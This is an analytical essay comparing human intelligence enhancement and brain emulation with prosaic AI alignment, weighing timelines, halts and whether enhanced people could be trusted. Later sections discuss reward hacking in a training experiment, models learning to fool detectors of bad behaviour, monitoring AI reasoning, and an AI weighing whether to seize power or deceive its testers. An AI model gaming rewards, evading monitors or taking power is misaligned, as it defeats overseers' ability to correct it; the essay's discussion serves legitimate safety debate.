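That would take the child of average parents to about 150. On the usual bell curve, one person in 2,300 already has an IQ that high, which is more than three million people worldwide. Alignment remains unsolved, but very few of them have worked on it. Benson-Tilsen's target is higher, at seven standard deviations above average, an IQ of 205, which would occur naturally in about one person in a trillion. To reach that from average parents, researchers would have to raise the same score by about 20 standard deviations, so the plan also needs exceptional parents, a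 better score or much more selection.

These sums assume that the variants' effects keep adding up far beyond the range anyone has measured. GeneSmith, a pseudonymous author whose company works on gene editing, thinks existing human variants add up to a predicted IQ of about 1,700. GeneSmith uses the figure to show how much room there is for enhancement, but doubts that such a person could exist, because limits such as the size of the birth canal would stop the gains first.

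MIRI also wants more than a high IQ. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares hope for people one or two steps beyond Einstein, who would notice when they were rationalising and would never expect a clever idea to work when it wouldn't. No polygenic score measures those abilities. Benson-Tilsen thinks wisdom, sanity and philosophical insight are probably even harder to amplify than intelligence and may have to turn up by chance. He proposes enhancing a great many people so that some of them have everything the job needs, which makes the programme bigger and probably slower.

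### What works so far

IVF is routine, and several companies are working on choosing embryos by polygenic score. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of twins whose genomes he had edited, targeting a single gene to protect them from HIV. Researchers have also bred mice from eggs and sperm grown in the laboratory. By late 2026 nobody had produced a child from laboratory-grown eggs or sperm, by repeated embryo selection, or with hundreds of genome edits.

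The main obstacle is getting a cell grown in a dish to develop into a healthy baby. The DNA in eggs and sperm carries chemical marks that control which genes are active, and a cell that researchers have grown and edited has the wrong marks. Benson-Tilsen called this the main bottleneck in 2024. In a 2026 *FAQ* about whether AI will come too soon for his plan, he still lists stem cell biology as the remaining work. But in *SFF's HSEE grant round*, also from 2026, he calls the genetic route "quite likely to work, technically speaking".

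He has some good reasons. Researchers can test most of the stem cell work in animals and find out fairly quickly whether a step has worked. Parents who want healthier children would pay for nearly the same technology, which gives companies a reason to develop it whatever happens with AI. Benson-Tilsen also argues that nobody needs to wait for a trial generation to grow up, because billions of living people already show which variants are associated with intelligence. That argument is fair for modest gains but weaker for an IQ of 205, since none of those people shows what happens at that level.

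Politics could also slow intelligence enhancement. *New cause area* (TsviBT, 2026) puts public support for using the technology at about 45 percent for preventing disease and 30 percent for raising intelligence. One reader replied that people who see another group as genetically inferior have nearly always mistreated it, and that inventors don't get to decide how society uses their technology. Benson-Tilsen, who posts as TsviBT, accepts that this problem needs serious work. He wants the technology to be cheap and widely available so that it doesn't create a small separate class.

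### Twenty years of growing up

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, guessed in 2025 that it would take 15 to 30 years to bring these methods into wide use. The children would then need at least 20 years to grow up and a few more to solve anything, so he expects the whole plan to take at least 40 to 50 years at full speed. GeneSmith is more hopeful and thinks researchers may be only five to eight years from being able to make such children, followed by a few decades while they grow up. The estimates differ partly because Millidge imagines about ten million births a year, using artificial wombs that don't exist yet, while GeneSmith is estimating when the first such children could be made.

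Benson-Tilsen gives no single date for the technology. He estimates that the children would need 15 to 20 years to grow up enough to contribute, citing the mathematician John von Neumann, who was making important contributions by about age 20.

AI is advancing faster than intelligence enhancement. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development. At that point, a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before the start of 2028, when a baby conceived on the day the forecast was published would be about five months old.

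They may be wrong. Their most important evidence is an estimate by METR, which measures AI abilities, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to (the range is 1.3 to 3 times), with AI responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) that such a researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not. But enhancement would arrive in time only if the forecast is wrong by decades.

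Benson-Tilsen thinks intelligence enhancement could arrive in time. He argues in his *FAQ* that nobody should be more than 80 percent sure of real AGI within 15 years, because current systems mostly copy skills that people have already demonstrated. He also expects AI to do little to speed up the most important research, because programming was never what held it back. METR's estimate counts against this second argument, although it measures progress at only one company and can't rule out a hard conceptual problem ahead. He concedes that genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless" if AGI does come within 15 years.

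### Enhancing adults instead

Upgrading adults would avoid the 20-year wait for children to grow up. *We have to Upgrade* (2023) argues for connecting brains to computers. It estimates that a useful upgrade is about 15 years away and that humans have about six years of control left, so the upgrade would arrive about nine years too late. One commenter gave the 15-year estimate essentially no chance. Even with a prototype that already worked on chimpanzees, the commenter wrote, adapting and testing it for people would probably take 15 years, and nobody has such a prototype.

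Benson-Tilsen is sceptical as well. Brain implants currently provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks a major effect on problem-solving would need more than a million. Editing adults' brain cells would raise intelligence by two or three standard deviations at best, because many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood. Each experiment would take months or years, and testing one volunteer for a year would produce only one data point. He says he would probably drop his own work to join a project to enhance adults on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but nobody has started one.

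### What the backers expect

Yudkowsky himself doubted that genetically engineered people would be ready in time. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a sane planet would shut AI down and work on enhancement, but that he didn't expect ours to do so. He called enhancement one of several "Hail Mary passes", meaning desperate long shots. He also suggested using brain scans to train people to stop rationalising, and releasing a billion well-behaved chatbots on Twitter to spread sanity. The chatbot proposal relies on prosaic alignment, so he was at least willing to include that approach among his long shots.

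Yudkowsky and Soares call the plan's success "very uncertain" and say they aren't experts in the biotechnology. GeneSmith thinks gene editing probably won't help without some kind of pause, and that clever people working on alignment now are the most likely to solve it. A commenter on the *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, who had spent years on enhancement before switching to alignment, doubted there was enough time for even one generation.

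Backers of intelligence enhancement openly admit that their plan fails the test of arriving in time. This is to their credit, and it fits the definition of a long shot. But pessimists don't usually give prosaic researchers credit for admitting that their methods might not be ready in time.

### Is a late plan worth anything?

Benson-Tilsen has a calculation to show that enhancement is worth speeding up even if AGI will probably arrive first. Suppose that in every year without AGI, there is a 5 percent chance that it arrives in the next. The chance that it arrives between year 40 and year 50 is

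0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.13 − 0.08 = 0.05.

If enhancement would save the world in year 50, bringing it forward to year 40 cuts the risk by about 5 percentage points. If the yearly chance of AGI is 10 percent, so that it probably comes within seven years, the benefit is still about 1 percentage point.

However, the benefit shrinks quickly after that, to about 1 in 8,000 at 20 percent a year. The calculation also assumes that enhancement is certain to save the world once it arrives, so any doubt about that lowers the benefit proportionately.

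A defender can reply that nobody knows the right yearly figure. Suppose AGI is nearly certain within a few years unless there is a halt, which has a 10 percent chance of happening and would reduce the yearly risk to 5 percent. Then bringing enhancement forward by ten years is worth about half a percentage point. That would be a lot for a small research programme to achieve, but almost all of the gain depends on a halt happening.

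Benson-Tilsen also suggests that the prospect of enhancement might delay AGI, leaving more time for enhancement to arrive. If people believed that a generation of geniuses was coming to cure diseases and make discoveries, they would have less reason to risk building AGI. He doesn't expect a large effect, since many people who build AI probably want money, power or status.

### The halt in the odds

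Yudkowsky and Soares propose enhancement only after a halt, which makes it easy to compare enhancement and prosaic alignment unfairly. To illustrate with invented odds, suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a halt. With a halt, enhancement has a 15 percent chance of leading to safe AI and prosaic alignment has a 10 percent chance. Without a halt, enhancement arrives too late to help and prosaic alignment has a 1 percent chance.

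| | With a halt | Without a halt | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement | 15% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Prosaic alignment | 10% | 1% | 1.9% |

With a halt in both cases, enhancement is only 1.5 times as likely to work as prosaic alignment. It seems 15 times as likely if enhancement after a halt, at 15 percent, is compared with prosaic alignment in a race, at 1 percent. Overall, prosaic alignment comes out slightly ahead, because it also has a small chance of working in the 90 percent of cases where governments don't stop anything.

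With the other numbers unchanged, enhancement comes out ahead overall if prosaic alignment has less than a 6 percent chance of succeeding after a halt. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how much a halt would help prosaic alignment research.

Enhancement also depends on how long the halt lasts. If a treaty has a 2 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 96 percent chance of lasting two years but only a 45 percent chance of lasting 40. Even a short halt could help prosaic alignment researchers, but it would do almost nothing for enhancement. The enhanced researchers would also need years or decades to work on alignment after they grow up, so on Millidge's timetable the halt might have to last 60 years. The treaty would have about a 30 percent chance of lasting that long.

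Other people who fear AI want to use a halt differently. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to pause frontier AI research for a couple of years so that the industry can make development safer before it resumes. This plan doesn't require waiting for enhanced children to grow up.

### Whether pessimists make the unfair comparison

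They do in at least one place. In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares consider the worry that enhanced researchers might seize power. They expect the problem to be manageable if the people start out visibly altruistic, their intelligence rises slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives. Then they say this is more feasible than "corporations trying to grow inscrutable superintelligences". A fair comparison would put prosaic alignment in the same well-designed institution, with the same patience and no competitors. (Whether enhanced people would stay altruistic is a separate question.)

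But they also explain why they think more time wouldn't save prosaic alignment, and Soares had already imagined AI research continuing after a halt. Their main reason is that if researchers can't tell a false solution from a true one, an extra decade may just give them more false solutions to believe in. Bensinger says slower AI progress would help about as much as giving alchemists ten years to make gold instead of one.

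The history of alchemy doesn't really support this. Alchemists' successors worked out chemistry, and eventually how to turn other elements into gold, with the same kind of brain. They had better instruments, more experiments and centuries of other people's mistakes to learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that researchers can't make those mistakes with superintelligence and recover. That is true of the last step, but during a halt researchers could spend decades making mistakes with weaker systems. How much that would help depends on whether lessons from weak AI carry over to strong AI, an old dispute that a halt doesn't settle.

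Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein to show that people can sometimes avoid all those mistakes. He worked out general relativity from a few small clues, long before satellite clocks could confirm it. But he also spent about 30 years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people would need to be more careful than Einstein, and they may be right that such people are possible. But the claim that people with somewhat better brains would stop making this kind of mistake is a prediction about people nobody has observed, and it needs as much evidence as a prediction about how an AI will behave when it becomes more capable.

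Benson-Tilsen gives a more personal reason. He spent about a decade on alignment, much of it at MIRI, and came to believe that putting more resources into it "basically doesn't help at the moment". He compares researchers to ancient Greeks who have 15 years to reach the Moon, and doubts that even 50 years would be enough to understand values and intelligence well enough to build a safe mind. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* he adds that a problem with only one try needs better thinking more than most problems do, because people can't use trial and error instead.

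The Greek example shows that 15 years can be far too short. But the people who reached the Moon had much the same brains as the Greeks, with more than 2,000 years of other people's work to build on. The example therefore supports a very long halt as much as it supports making humans smarter. A long halt could provide the century that Yudkowsky says we won't get, but not the unlimited retries, and nobody has shown how much of the difficulty would remain.

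Benson-Tilsen makes a stronger argument in his *FAQ* when he asks, "We pause, and then what?" If nobody uses the time to make progress on a lasting solution, the world will face the same problem again with a weaker treaty. Bringing a solution forward by a year is worth as much as extending the halt by a year. This is a good reason to start slow biological research now, and GeneSmith makes the same case while still considering ordinary alignment work the more likely route. But the argument is an equally good reason to start slow AI research now.

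Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes compare intelligence enhancement given plenty of time with prosaic alignment done in a rush, but they also argue that more time wouldn't make prosaic alignment work. They could be right, though nobody has worked out the argument in enough detail to say whether prosaic alignment's chances after a long halt are 10 percent, which would make enhancement slightly better, or a tenth of a percent, which would make it far better.

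### Who has all the eggs in one basket

The philosopher William MacAskill started an argument about this in 2025 when he reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thought the book's proposed ban was extremely unlikely, could do harm if governments carried it out badly, and distracted people from practical work on alignment and regulation. Bensinger replied that MacAskill wanted humanity to rely entirely on one approach. As Bensinger read him, MacAskill was counting on AI progress to stay gradual and on companies to solve alignment as they went along.

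MacAskill said this wasn't his view. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 1 to 10 percent and wants to try everything that might help, including technical research, government monitoring of computing power and ways to slow the most dangerous period of AI progress. He thought the book came closer than he did to relying on a single plan. He also asked how anyone could be sure that current work was insufficient and that only a global moratorium would make a difference. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, told Bensinger that he had misread the review, and Bensinger admitted he had been somewhat overconfident about what MacAskill believed.

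Yudkowsky and Soares use the same image in their supplement, where they warn against putting all the eggs in one basket and recommend looking into several paths that don't involve AI. But all of these paths depend on a halt happening first. If the chance of a halt is 10 percent, even 20 perfect plans for what to do afterwards could not raise the chance of survival by more than 10 percentage points. MacAskill's measures don't all depend on a treaty, so his argument is stronger on this point.

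MacAskill's varied measures might all fall short together, though. A commenter asked how a collection of small measures was supposed to add up to a delay of several decades, or to an AGI that doesn't kill everyone. If alignment is as hard as the pessimists think, research grants, safety tests and reporting rules could all achieve their immediate aims and still not be enough. Variety helps much more if alignment is moderately hard than if it is extremely hard, and the two sides disagree about how hard it is.

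Benson-Tilsen's argument for funding enhancement doesn't depend on settling whether it could arrive in time. He asks whether a person would rather be the 3,000th to work on AI safety or the third to work on speeding up enhancement. In *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* (2025), he asks donors to accept only that AGI within two decades isn't nearly certain. Someone who thinks prosaic alignment is the better bet could still give him money, because the next dollar may do more good in a neglected field. This is much easier to argue than the claim that humanity should stop working on prosaic alignment and wait for smarter people.

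## Intelligence enhancement: whether enhanced humans could be trusted

If a halt lasted long enough for enhanced children to grow up, Yudkowsky and Soares would want some of them to design a superintelligence. Everyone else would then have to trust people much smarter than themselves, though pessimists say nobody should trust an AI that is much smarter than humans. Critics see the double standard most clearly here, because researchers can't read the goals in a human brain any better than those in a neural network.

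### Minds that nobody can take apart

John David Pressman made this argument in the 2023 comment where he answered Soares with the history of the Wright brothers. He thinks the dispute depends on how far people can trust a complex system they can't understand by analysing its parts. He reads Soares as saying they can't trust it nearly enough to let it become superintelligent. Pressman replied that the same answer would rule out enhanced humans and uploads. He told Soares that nobody who is afraid of machines smarter than people would be comfortable with people of IQ 300 "walking around with normal status drives and animal instincts".

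Pressman also complained that Soares kept saying he welcomed greater minds and objected only to this way of making them. He thought Soares should admit how much of a future with such minds his argument meant giving up. Pressman didn't think this made the argument wrong, but he thought someone who gives up so much should check the reasoning very carefully.

Someone who holds both kinds of mind to the same standard could still trust both or neither. Pressman leans towards trusting networks. He points out that when researchers remove parts of a network, later parts often correct the errors without any retraining. He also thinks pessimists read too much into the odd strings of text that make language models behave bizarrely. He attributes this behavior to an ordinary software mistake, in which the strings were included in the models' vocabulary but never appeared in training.

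One of Pressman's own experiments is less reassuring. He trained a model to write text that would get a "yes" from a second model, which was more likely to answer yes if the text already contained the word. The first model became a little more agreeable, then began its sentences with "yes", and ended up writing nothing else. Developers usually handle this by stopping the training early. Pressman rejects that remedy because the bad goal has already shaped the model by then, and he says developers should ideally never create a misaligned agent at any stage of training. He prefers to change what the training rewards. But he noticed the fault because it was so obvious, and he could delete the model and start again, which nobody could do with an enhanced child.

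### What people can do to an AI but not to a child

Beren Millidge argues that enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. An AI might not want power, but many humans clearly do, clever sociopaths can plan a coup, and wealth and power tend to corrupt people.

Millidge compares AI with enhanced humans on six points, beginning with how well people understand the mind they are making. AI developers know the learning method, the training data and what the training rewards. Nobody knows the brain's learning method or how it represents rewards. Enhancers would control only the genome, so to choose a child's character they would have to know how small genetic differences affect it. Millidge thinks that is about as hard as predicting what a network will learn from its data, and each experiment would take 20 years.

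Developers can also read much of an AI's reasoning, because many models write it out before they answer. If a model reasoned in internal signals instead, researchers could train detectors on those signals, or feed them to a copy of the model and prompt it to explain them. Developers can monitor an AI without giving it any sign that they are doing so. Brain scans reveal far less about a person's reasoning, and people notice when they are in a scanner.

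Millidge also argues that developers can choose an AI's training data and keep the AI in a simulation for as long as they like. Children find things out for themselves, and they sometimes learn the opposite of what a teacher tells them because they recognise propaganda. If an AI goes wrong, its developers can pause it, go back to a saved version and try again, or train copies of that version in different ways.

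Developers can trace an AI's bad behavior to particular weights, at least roughly, and change them. The nearest equivalent for people would be to stimulate the brain's reward system, which is much cruder. Once developers have one safe AI, they can also copy it, while every enhanced person would be a new case. If a tenth of enhanced people turned out to be sociopaths with IQs of 300 plotting to take over, Millidge writes, society could execute them, imprison them for life or try to brainwash them. He thinks any of these would quickly lead to dystopia.

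He concedes that enhancement has the advantage of being slow. Society would have decades to prepare, and after the first births it would have another 10 to 20 years to watch how the children were turning out.

Millidge's comparison shows that people can correct an AI more easily than a person, but MIRI argues that humans need much less correcting. Parents can't edit their children's brains or go back to a saved copy, yet most children grow up with no wish to kill anyone. Some of the tools for correcting an AI are also less useful than they sound. Millidge admits that when developers retrain a model until its bad behavior disappears, they may only have taught it to fool their detector, as Yudkowsky expects.

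Being able to copy a mind isn't always an advantage either. Suppose each mind has a 5 percent chance of being secretly dangerous. Twenty copies of one AI are all safe or all dangerous, and there is a 5 percent chance that they are all dangerous. In a team of 20 people whose characters vary independently, the chance of at least one dangerous member is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent,

but the chance of a dangerous majority is only about one in two billion. The people are the safer team if it takes a majority to do harm, and the AIs are safer if one traitor is enough. The people also have to be independent. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen warns that the first enhanced generation might form a close community whose members make the same mistakes and don't check one another. They would then be more like copies.

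### Whether values come from genes or from books

Millidge thinks enhancement could beat AI alignment only if human values are special, either because only a biological human can hold them or because people have some access to them that no AI could learn. He doesn't believe either. He thinks the values people most want an AI to have, such as fairness and concern for strangers, are mainly cultural. People learn them from one another, largely through language, and often have to hold them against inborn selfishness. A language model can learn them from the same words, and he points out that current models already have a strong grasp of morality.

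His own example of the sociopath counts against this. A clever sociopath has learned the same ethics as everyone else but doesn't care about it. Most people seem to have some inborn sympathy or shame that makes them care about what they're taught, and Millidge accepts that human values partly originate in innate rewards. But many people with plenty of natural sympathy have kept slaves, so good instincts without a good culture aren't enough. If both matter, enhanced humans have an advantage over AI, but a smaller one than "pre-aligned" suggests.

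Millidge also doubts that human values would stay the same. He argues that our values have changed so much that past societies would consider us misaligned. He sees no reason to define whatever future humans come to value as correct without doing the same for AI. Changing values are a serious problem for anyone who would hand the distant future to enhanced humans. They matter less for MIRI's plan, which only needs a group of researchers to keep roughly their present values for the decades it takes to solve alignment.

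### MIRI's reply, premise by premise

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that enhanced people would not pose a major alignment problem. Their first premise is that humans come "pre-aligned". They say that the smartest people alive have the same basic concern for others as the rest of us, and that slightly smarter people would still have the same kind of brain.

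The human record is good evidence that kindness survives a rise in intelligence, at least within the range people have observed. It doesn't provide the understanding of a mind that pessimists demand from AI research, because nobody can look inside a brain and verify that a person will stay kind. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a track record, and so do prosaic researchers, but pessimists object that the researchers' record only covers conditions like those of the test. The human record deserves more weight because it is far longer and includes many people who had real power to do harm, though many of them used it.

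Yudkowsky and Soares also think it would be enough to enhance researchers to one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann. These researchers wouldn't have to stay sane while becoming superintelligences with minds millions of times larger. Because their minds would change far less, it would be much easier to meet the demand that good behavior last as a mind becomes more capable.

Critics often attack a plan that MIRI doesn't defend. Some imagine people with an IQ of 300, which is more than 13 standard deviations above average. On the usual bell curve, about one person in 10⁴⁰ would have an IQ that high, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so nobody can say what such a person would be like. Millidge imagines millions of enhanced people, who would end up running the economy. Pressman's and Millidge's objections are much weaker against a research team of people slightly cleverer than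 von Neumann.

But even MIRI's "modest" enhancement would produce people cleverer than anyone who has ever lived, so the track record used to justify trusting them includes nobody quite as intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares also hope for sounder judgement, which may be a bigger change than the gain in IQ. Their plan therefore assumes that enhancement can greatly change people's judgement while hardly changing their motives. That is possible, since someone can have excellent judgement and an ordinary character, but nobody has observed it at this level.

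Pessimists who favor enhancement want to raise intelligence slowly, which would give observers time to see whether each step had changed people's characters before anyone took the next. A person who turns out badly is unlikely to kill everyone, so society could learn from early mistakes with enhanced people, as it couldn't with a superintelligence. AI companies make a similar argument for releasing slightly stronger models one at a time. Pessimists reply that some model will be the first able to defeat its overseers, and that no one will have tested that situation with earlier models. The same objection applies to enhancement, because some group of enhanced people would also be the first able to defeat its overseers.

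The condition that the people "start out visibly altruistic" can apply to adults but not to embryos, which the most developed methods work on. Enhancers could choose kind parents, select genes associated with kindness, or wait until the children had grown up and recruit the kindest. If they waited, the candidates would already be clever enough to know what the recruiters wanted to see. Soares's imaginary dictator Bob behaves well in his trial for the same reason. Vanessa Kosoy, who is pessimistic about prosaic alignment, writes in *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* that people bred for friendliness might learn to game the measurements, though breeding friendly humans might still be much easier than aligning AI.

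Benson-Tilsen doesn't think anyone should rely on choosing good people. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he says that giving enhancement only to the morally good is largely infeasible and ethically fraught. Companies already sell embryo screening to parents who want to avoid disease, and society would have good reason to demand equal access to such a similar technology. MIRI could let everyone have the technology and still choose carefully whom it hires to work on superintelligence. But the people it turned down would also be brilliant, and something would have to stop them from building AI on their own.

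He has changed his emphasis on what the parents would be like. In *Downside risks of genomic selection* (2022), he thought that parents willing to pay for genomic selection would probably be unusually caring and sane, though he listed the opposite as a possible risk. In the later essay, he considers that they might be overconfident, unscrupulous or inclined to enlist their children in a cause. The last concern would apply to someone who has a child in order to solve alignment.

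MIRI's final safeguard is a well-designed institution. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the usual problems of managing experts matter much more when the experts are making a superintelligence. Ordinary people, whom Yudkowsky and Soares don't trust to recognise a real solution, would presumably have to design the institution and decide whether to let its staff switch anything on. The plan therefore relies on the enhanced researchers, not present-day people, to check their own answer, and the researchers would have to be right on the first try.

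### "Back off and augment"

Yudkowsky defended human intelligence enhancement in an exchange with Kosoy. Kosoy's review had divided the field into "Prosers", who learn by experimenting on working systems, and "Poets", who prefer to solve problems on paper before they appear in practice. Kosoy, a Poet, counted Yudkowsky as one too. Yudkowsky objected that he didn't expect either paper solutions or experiments on weak systems to work. He wrote that his message to humanity was "back off and augment", not "back off and solve it with a clever theory".

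Kosoy asked what augmented people would do if it was neither of those things. Yudkowsky answered that they could solve the problem however they liked, once they no longer counted on things that sometimes don't work. He said he had guesses, but that any group that still needed his hints should "wait and augment harder".

One reader found this coy. Another thought it discouraged newcomers, since many physicists who could never have discovered quantum mechanics did useful work once someone explained it to them. Yudkowsky's defenders pointed out that he had already published more than a million words of explanation. His answer also has some logic to it, because if people today could describe the solution, they wouldn't need smarter people to find it. But if an AI company said its AI would solve alignment however it liked, and that an AI that needed hints should just be made smarter, Yudkowsky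 would take that as proof the company had no plan.

Some readers said Yudkowsky's plan to enhance human intelligence was a worse version of OpenAI's plan to have AIs do alignment research. One argued that if a mind can become far more intelligent and keep its good values, AI alignment must be much easier than Yudkowsky thinks. This reader reasoned that developers can control AIs in ways that society would never allow with people, and have stronger incentives to do so.

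That argument works only if the AI already has good values. As another reader put it, enhancement is the biology problem of raising the intelligence of people who presumably already care about others, while OpenAI has the computer science problem of making something intelligent care.

A third reader explained why pessimists think humans care and language models don't. Current models produce good outputs, but pessimists think the cause has nothing to do with being nice. It might be closer to a drive to make certain patterns of text, and a much smarter model with that drive might fill the world with those patterns. Such a model would never have been nice, whereas humans are at least somewhat nice on the inside and should stay that way unless someone radically rearranges their brains.

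### Good outputs and good intentions

Carlsmith accepts much of this answer. He thinks it quite plausible that today's models have strange motives beneath their good behavior. Although he was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his essay, he called it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in an AI smarter than people. But he doesn't think strange motives have to end in disaster.

He says how exact an AI's values need to be depends on what the AI is for. An AI that will run the universe forever, with no one able to correct it, needs values that are almost exactly right. An AI that follows instructions has to refuse opportunities to seize power, and it might do that for slightly odd reasons. Suppose one AI won't lie because it cares about honesty, and another cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some unusual cases. The second AI is still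 safe if it refuses to lie when lying would help it take over. Two honest people probably wouldn't agree about every bizarre hypothetical either.

Carlsmith compares an AI with strange motives to a network that recognises cats in a strange way. The network can still sort almost any new photograph correctly, but if asked for the most catlike image possible, it might produce something grotesque. He thinks refusing to seize power is more like sorting photographs, and that pessimists too often assume it is like producing the most catlike image. He admits that strange motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict, and that his argument doesn't help if the AI is deliberately deceiving its testers.

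A mind could fall between producing good outputs and having good intentions if it had odd motives that reliably stopped it from doing the worst things. Human kindness comes from a messy mix of impulses and habits that nobody understands, and Carlsmith says the whole system's behavior matters more than whether its parts are tidy. People have an extra reason to trust each other, because they know from experience what it is like to care about someone and other people have the same kind of brain. That reason doesn't extend to AI, and it supports the pessimists' claim that humans are a better starting point.

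It is unclear how close to perfect a powerful agent's values have to be. One old argument for pessimism is that even a small error in an AI's values would ruin the future if the AI pursued them with enough power. Carlsmith points out that the same reasoning applies between humans, since no two people have exactly the same values. Pessimists who find that conclusion absurd should explain what is different about AI, and those who accept it should worry more about powerful people.

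Carlsmith also gives the best reply, which is that AIs are psychologically much further from humans than humans are from each other. He quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the book doesn't lean heavily on the old argument, because current methods are too poor to get even that close. If so, the pessimists think humans are near enough to the target and AI is nowhere near it, rather than demanding perfect values from an AI and only decent ones from a person. That would clear them of a double standard here, but it is a factual claim, and the behavior of today's models is evidence about it. Carlsmith thinks people worried about alignment too often treat a model's bad behavior in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard, without treating good behavior as evidence that it is easier.

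He describes an AI's decision about whether to go rogue in terms of four things. They are how much it wants the power, how content it is without it, how strongly it objects to the methods, and how much it fears failure. The same description fits a person, and it shows why having the same emotions as everyone else might not be enough. Suppose someone values seizing power at 10 points and would lose 40 if the attempt failed. With a chance p of success, trying is worthwhile when

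10p > 40(1 − p), or p > 0.8.

Someone who would never attempt a betrayal with a 5 percent chance of success would attempt it if enhancement raised the chance to 90 percent, even if their feelings stayed the same. If their conscience also took 20 points off the value of any attempt, betrayal wouldn't be worthwhile even if success were certain. MIRI's plan needs people with this kind of conscience, but years of good behavior under supervision wouldn't distinguish them from people who were only afraid of getting caught.

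Carlsmith says the classic argument about AI risk implies that even an AI with perfect human virtue would take over, by finding some route that its scruples allowed. If that is a good reason to fear a virtuous AI, it is also a reason to worry about a virtuous enhanced human, though a person can't copy themselves or think a thousand times faster. The plan's safety therefore depends more on MIRI's limit on how far enhancement should go than on the claim that humans start out aligned.

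### Whether cleverer people would behave more safely

Benson-Tilsen can't rely on choosing altruists, so he has to argue that the world would be safer if people in general were more intelligent. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he starts with a test from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Hardly anyone thinks that making humanity stupider would reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest, so a higher level is probably safer. He says this isn't a proof, and in part 2 he offers the counterargument that laws and customs have adapted to people as they are now, so a rapid change might weaken society's control over dangerous technology.

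He also argues that good results take more knowledge than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a successful operation takes a great deal of knowledge. Extra intelligence should therefore help people who are trying to make AI safe more than people who might destroy the world by accident.

However, building AI also takes difficult ideas, and Benson-Tilsen's second essay gives several reasons why enhancement might help AI development more than alignment. AI developers can test many ideas at once and combine the ones that work. Alignment researchers often have to learn a list of known dead ends before they can contribute, and the most important problems may not appear until the AI is already dangerous. He suggests that somewhat cleverer people would speed up AI development, while alignment would benefit mainly from the very cleverest.

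It also wouldn't be enough for enhanced humans to speed up alignment and AI development equally. If alignment needs 60 more years and dangerous AI needs 20, doubling the speed of both reduces the times to 30 and 10. Dangerous AI still arrives before alignment is solved, and the disaster comes ten years sooner.

Benson-Tilsen's most interesting argument is that cleverer AI researchers might stop developing AI. Most of the people who lead AI development don't want everyone to die, and he thinks they would give it up if they understood the danger. He compares this to how people react to a needle that has just been in the arm of someone with HIV. They can't see the virus, but if they understand infection they will pull away at once. He also expects AI researchers to find it harder to dismiss a warning from many people who are plainly cleverer and better informed than they are.

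Benson-Tilsen's claim is narrower than the assumption MIRI's founders made that intelligence would bring morality. He assumes that AI leaders already have the right goal, staying alive, and expects that intelligence will let them see what threatens it. He concedes that very clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but he thinks this gets harder as the danger becomes more vivid.

A commenter on the second essay offered some evidence against him. By the commenter's estimate, millions of people have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them are trying to do anything about the risk from AI. The commenter concluded that intelligence does surprisingly little to help people see which problems matter most. People who think the danger is exaggerated can easily explain the inaction, but pessimists have to accept that most of the cleverest people alive have missed or ignored what pessimists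 consider an obvious threat to everyone's life. Benson-Tilsen said the commenter had raised a good question, which showed the value of improving other traits as well, whether through genes or better parenting.

His own essay contains a similar worry, that enhancement might make people more capable without making them wiser. He imagines a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength, which would be disastrous unless the child also had an adult's self-control.

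Benson-Tilsen, who is working to make enhancement possible, describes highly enhanced people as "out of distribution", AI researchers' term for situations unlike those a system was trained on. He says society might be worse at teaching them values, persuading them that AI is dangerous, and noticing when they lie. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people with human brains and emotions to remain comprehensible to the rest of us, but Benson-Tilsen isn't sure they would.

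## Brain emulation

Uploading avoids some of the guesswork about enhanced children, because it would copy an adult whose character other people already know. MIRI's leaders have recommended it, though only briefly. In a footnote to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI says that Soares and Yudkowsky want people to become smarter, for example through uploading, before they try to solve alignment. In another footnote, MIRI mentions Soares's proposal that researchers work on emulation or enhancement instead of building new AI, and says that "the risks are far lower and success criteria are a lot clearer".

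### From a brain to a program

After a workshop of experts in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the best-known technical plan in *Whole Brain Emulation*. They say a simulation only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes as the original brain.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary to illustrate how imitating a person differs from emulating their brain. The model could copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood event that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

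To make an emulation, technicians would first preserve a brain's structure with chemicals. Current methods only work on a dead brain. They would then cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice under an electron microscope. Software would trace each neuron from slice to slice, and people would correct its mistakes. The result would be a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

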